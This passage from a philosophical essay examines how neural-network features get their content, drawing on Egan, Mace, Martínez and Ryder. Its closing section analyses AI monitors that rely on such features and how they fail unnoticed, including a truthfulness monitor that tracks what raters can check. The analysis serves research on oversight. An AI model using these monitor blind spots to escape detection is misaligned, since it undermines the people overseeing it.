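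Purposes don't justify just any label. Nobody could say that a brain state represents share prices unless it tracked them, which would require some causal connection with the market. Within such limits, an engineer studying how the network processes pixels could call a feature that reads hue "red", and a factory that uses it to sort tiles could call it "square". Firing on a red circle would then be an error under the factory's label but not the engineer's. Egan accepts in *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that a state has accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss.

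Bergman borrows this idea to argue that scientists usually name one content because a single label is a convenient way to refer to part of a profile. Unlike Egan, he thinks the whole profile exists regardless of what anyone wants to explain. Egan argues in *Content is pragmatic* that even Nicholas Shea, whose theory is meant to find contents in nature, arrives at determinate ones only by relying on pragmatic considerations.

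However, the purpose of an explanation may not determine a single content, since "red" and "square" explain equally well why the network classified its training images correctly. Other critics think Egan gives content too small a role. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues that in some areas of cognitive science, content is part of the theory and not only a gloss on it.

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, reach a conclusion like Egan's from the way neuroscientists describe groups of neurons. In a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues, two monkeys watched moving red and green dots and had to judge either their main colour or their main direction of movement. Most of the recorded neurons responded to a mixture of variables. But the activity of the whole group varied with colour along one direction and with movement along another, roughly at right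 angles to it. Two neurons are enough to show how this works. If

*n*₁ = ½*X* + ½*Y* and *n*₂ = ½*X* − ½*Y*,

then neither neuron alone reveals *X* or *Y*, but their sum equals *X* and their difference equals *Y*.

Hacohen and Vishne conclude that one vehicle, the group, has two contents. They also hold that representation is exclusive, because a state that represents red is wrong whenever red is absent, whatever else is present. They compare this exclusivity to that of marriage, where someone could be legally married to one person under one country's law and to a different person under another's. Similarly, a state can represent both *X* and *Y* only relative to different factors, such as two biological functions. Both functions are present together in nature, and only an investigator can consider one without the other, so contents depend partly on investigators.

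If this is right, Bergman's profiles can't exist independently of anyone's interests. But the comparison with marriage suggests they might, since the person is married in the first country whether or not anyone is thinking about that country. Likewise, firing on a red circle can satisfy one norm and break another without anyone thinking about either.

The example also depends on treating the whole group as the vehicle. Interpretability researchers would usually count the two directions as two features, each with its own content. The red-square feature is a single direction, so they couldn't divide it this way.

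### Vehicles can be indeterminate too

Egan's view requires real vehicles for people to interpret. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace questions whether neuroscientists have shown that any exist. The usual argument is that a pattern of activity is real if researchers can find it again with other tools, at other times and in other brains. But researchers then need a standard for calling two patterns the same. The vehicle might be a neuron's individual electrical pulses, a sequence of them or their average rate. For a group of neurons, it might be which cells are active or how they connect. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because connections differ between brains and change within each brain.

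In practice, neuroscientists smooth and average their data until patterns match. Mace thinks this is reasonable science but poor evidence that the vehicles are real, because averaging can merge different patterns or remove the details that matter.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, add that researchers find vehicles by looking for signals that correlate with a variable, such as the onset of a cue. The researchers provisionally treat that variable as the content, then revise the content and the vehicle together. If contents depend on purposes, vehicles found this way may depend on them too. Egan can reply that a finished theory might describe the mechanism in purely causal terms, however researchers discovered it. Mace and Roskies grant that such a theory may be possible, but object that it leaves out an essential part of the science.

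Shagrir objects in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that the computation may be no more determinate than the vehicle. For example, a circuit whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high stands for true, but "or" if high stands for false. *Troubles with mathematical contents* argues that the numbers and functions Egan assigns to a mechanism are also indeterminate.

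Researchers can read every activation in an artificial network exactly, but they still have to choose what counts as the feature. In the earlier two-input network, the output's value could represent a mixture of colour and shape, while whether it passes 0.5 could represent "red". The profile therefore depends on which of these is treated as the feature.

The rest of the network can sometimes settle what counts as the vehicle. If later layers receive only a yes-or-no signal, there is good reason to treat firing as the vehicle. The question is harder to answer for a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, because the autoencoder may merge directions that the network keeps apart. Li and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

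### Judging labels by their predictions

Instrumentalists about science hold that a theory should predict what people observe, whether or not the things it mentions exist. Li and colleagues describe their aim in the bracket experiment as instrumentalist. They treat hierarchical structure as part of a scientific model of a network, and are satisfied if its traces predict the network's answers, even if the structure doesn't produce them. They don't offer this as a theory of content, but it suggests one way to label a feature, which is to choose the name that best predicts what the feature or the network will do.

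Instrumentalism avoids arguments about what a feature really represents, and it offers a clear way to choose between labels once the feature can be tested on a red circle. If the feature fires, the label "red" predicted correctly and "square" did not. But someone who treats the firing as an error can keep "square", and the two accounts then disagree only about which responses are errors. An instrumentalist has to say either that this disagreement is empty or, like Egan, that some purpose settles it.

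Interpreting the feature as "red" or as "square" gives the same predictions until a red circle is available, so an instrumentalist needs other evidence, such as comparisons across the many similar networks in the bracket experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions may not hold for real-world models.

A good predictor can also be a bad guide to changing a network. In the bracket models, some attention heads predicted the nesting rule while working against it, so an engineer who strengthened those heads to encourage nesting could get the opposite result.

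### A common source for the candidates

Martínez wants a single content but thinks it is a mistake to pick one candidate and discard the others. The mechanism in Democritus spread because something kept orange, round things nutritious, and that was the reproduction of peaches. Martínez therefore builds the content in three steps:

1. Start with properties whose frequent coincidence helped the mechanism spread, such as being orange and round and being nutritious.
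2. Find the process that keeps them together.
3. Add every other property that this process keeps together with them.

The result is the kind "peach", and other starting pairs should usually lead to the same kind. The method requires a process that explains why the properties coincide, so it assigns no content when they coincide by chance.

*On thinking of kinds* (Ryder, 2006) bases a similar proposal on a theory of how brain cells learn. In this theory, each main branch of a cell adjusts its connections until it contributes as much to the cell's output as the other branches do. A branch that receives signals about beaks can match one that receives signals about feathers, because both are signs of birds, but branches that receive signals about green balls and whistles can't keep matching, because nothing makes those occur together. Ryder argues that a cell whose branches match represents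 the source of the correlation, which is birds in the first example.

This account allows for error. If a dog triggers a cell that is learning to respond to cats, and the cell's branches then match less well, dogs don't help explain the cell's success and aren't part of its content. If two kinds both explain the matching, the cell doesn't distinguish them and its content is equivocal. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, accepts that the model shows how cells could learn to detect sources of correlation, but argues that it can explain misrepresentation without biological functions.

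The proposal is most attractive for a feature that gives equal weight to colour and shape, where nothing in the network favours either. In the earlier example of a drawing program, the choice of class is the common source of colour and shape, so the feature would represent "the program chose the first class". This gives the feature one content instead of two but, oddly, it also means that firing on a red square drawn by hand would be an error, because the program made no choice.

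It is also hard to say how much of the process to include. Martínez imagines that the whole Earth is one self-regulating system. The planet's iron core would then be among the properties that the system holds together with peaches. He proposes choosing the process that holds the fewest properties together. In the drawing program, that would be the choice of class, since the whole program also fixes properties such as image size.

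A feature that responds only to colour is a harder case because it has never used shape, even though colour and shape still have a common source. Ryder's cells are supposed to balance their inputs, whereas gradient descent can strongly favour one of them. Saying that a feature represents "the first class" whether it combines two signs of that class or relies on one would hide this difference.

### Relying on a feature with two contents

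Suppose operators want to catch squares, so they set a monitor to raise an alarm whenever the red-square feature fires. The monitor receives 100 squares, 20 of them blue, and 900 circles, 90 of them red. In Martínez's framework, each kind of outcome has a value. Here a missed square has a value of −10 and a false alarm −1. The table shows the result for each way the feature might respond.

| Feature fires on | Squares missed | False alarms | Total cost |
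|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 20 | 90 | 290 |
| Square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and square | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Red or square | 0 | 90 | 90 |

None of the four would have hurt performance on the training images. The operators can't tell from the profile {red, square} which row to expect, because the profile describes what the feature represents, not how it will respond.

The operators still have a standard of error because they want the monitor to detect squares. An alarm for a red circle is therefore a false alarm, even if the feature correctly represents red. However, they can no longer estimate the monitor's reliability from its label. To estimate it, they need to know how the feature would respond to different inputs, which can be definite even if the feature's content is not.

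A profile of a feature's contents can help people decide what to test in a monitor. Li and colleagues point out that well-understood instruments come with engineering tolerances, which specify the cases where the instruments may fail. A similar list for a monitor could sensibly start with the inputs on which the contents in the profile differ.

But the monitor may give no warning for these inputs. If it records only whether the feature fired, a red circle and a red square can produce the same record. Recording the exact activation sometimes helps. In the two-input network, the output is 1 for a red square and 0.9 for a red circle, though in a real network other variation could easily hide this difference.

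Sharing a feature between monitors creates another problem. If one team retrains it to ignore red circles, a second team that uses it to count red objects will get worse results. Each team may believe it is correcting the feature's errors.

The same difficulty affects a monitor for false statements if its feature has the profile {false, the raters think it false}. The monitor may look reliable on statements the raters can check, because the two variables nearly always agree there. But people most need the monitor for statements the raters can't check, where the two variables are much more likely to differ.
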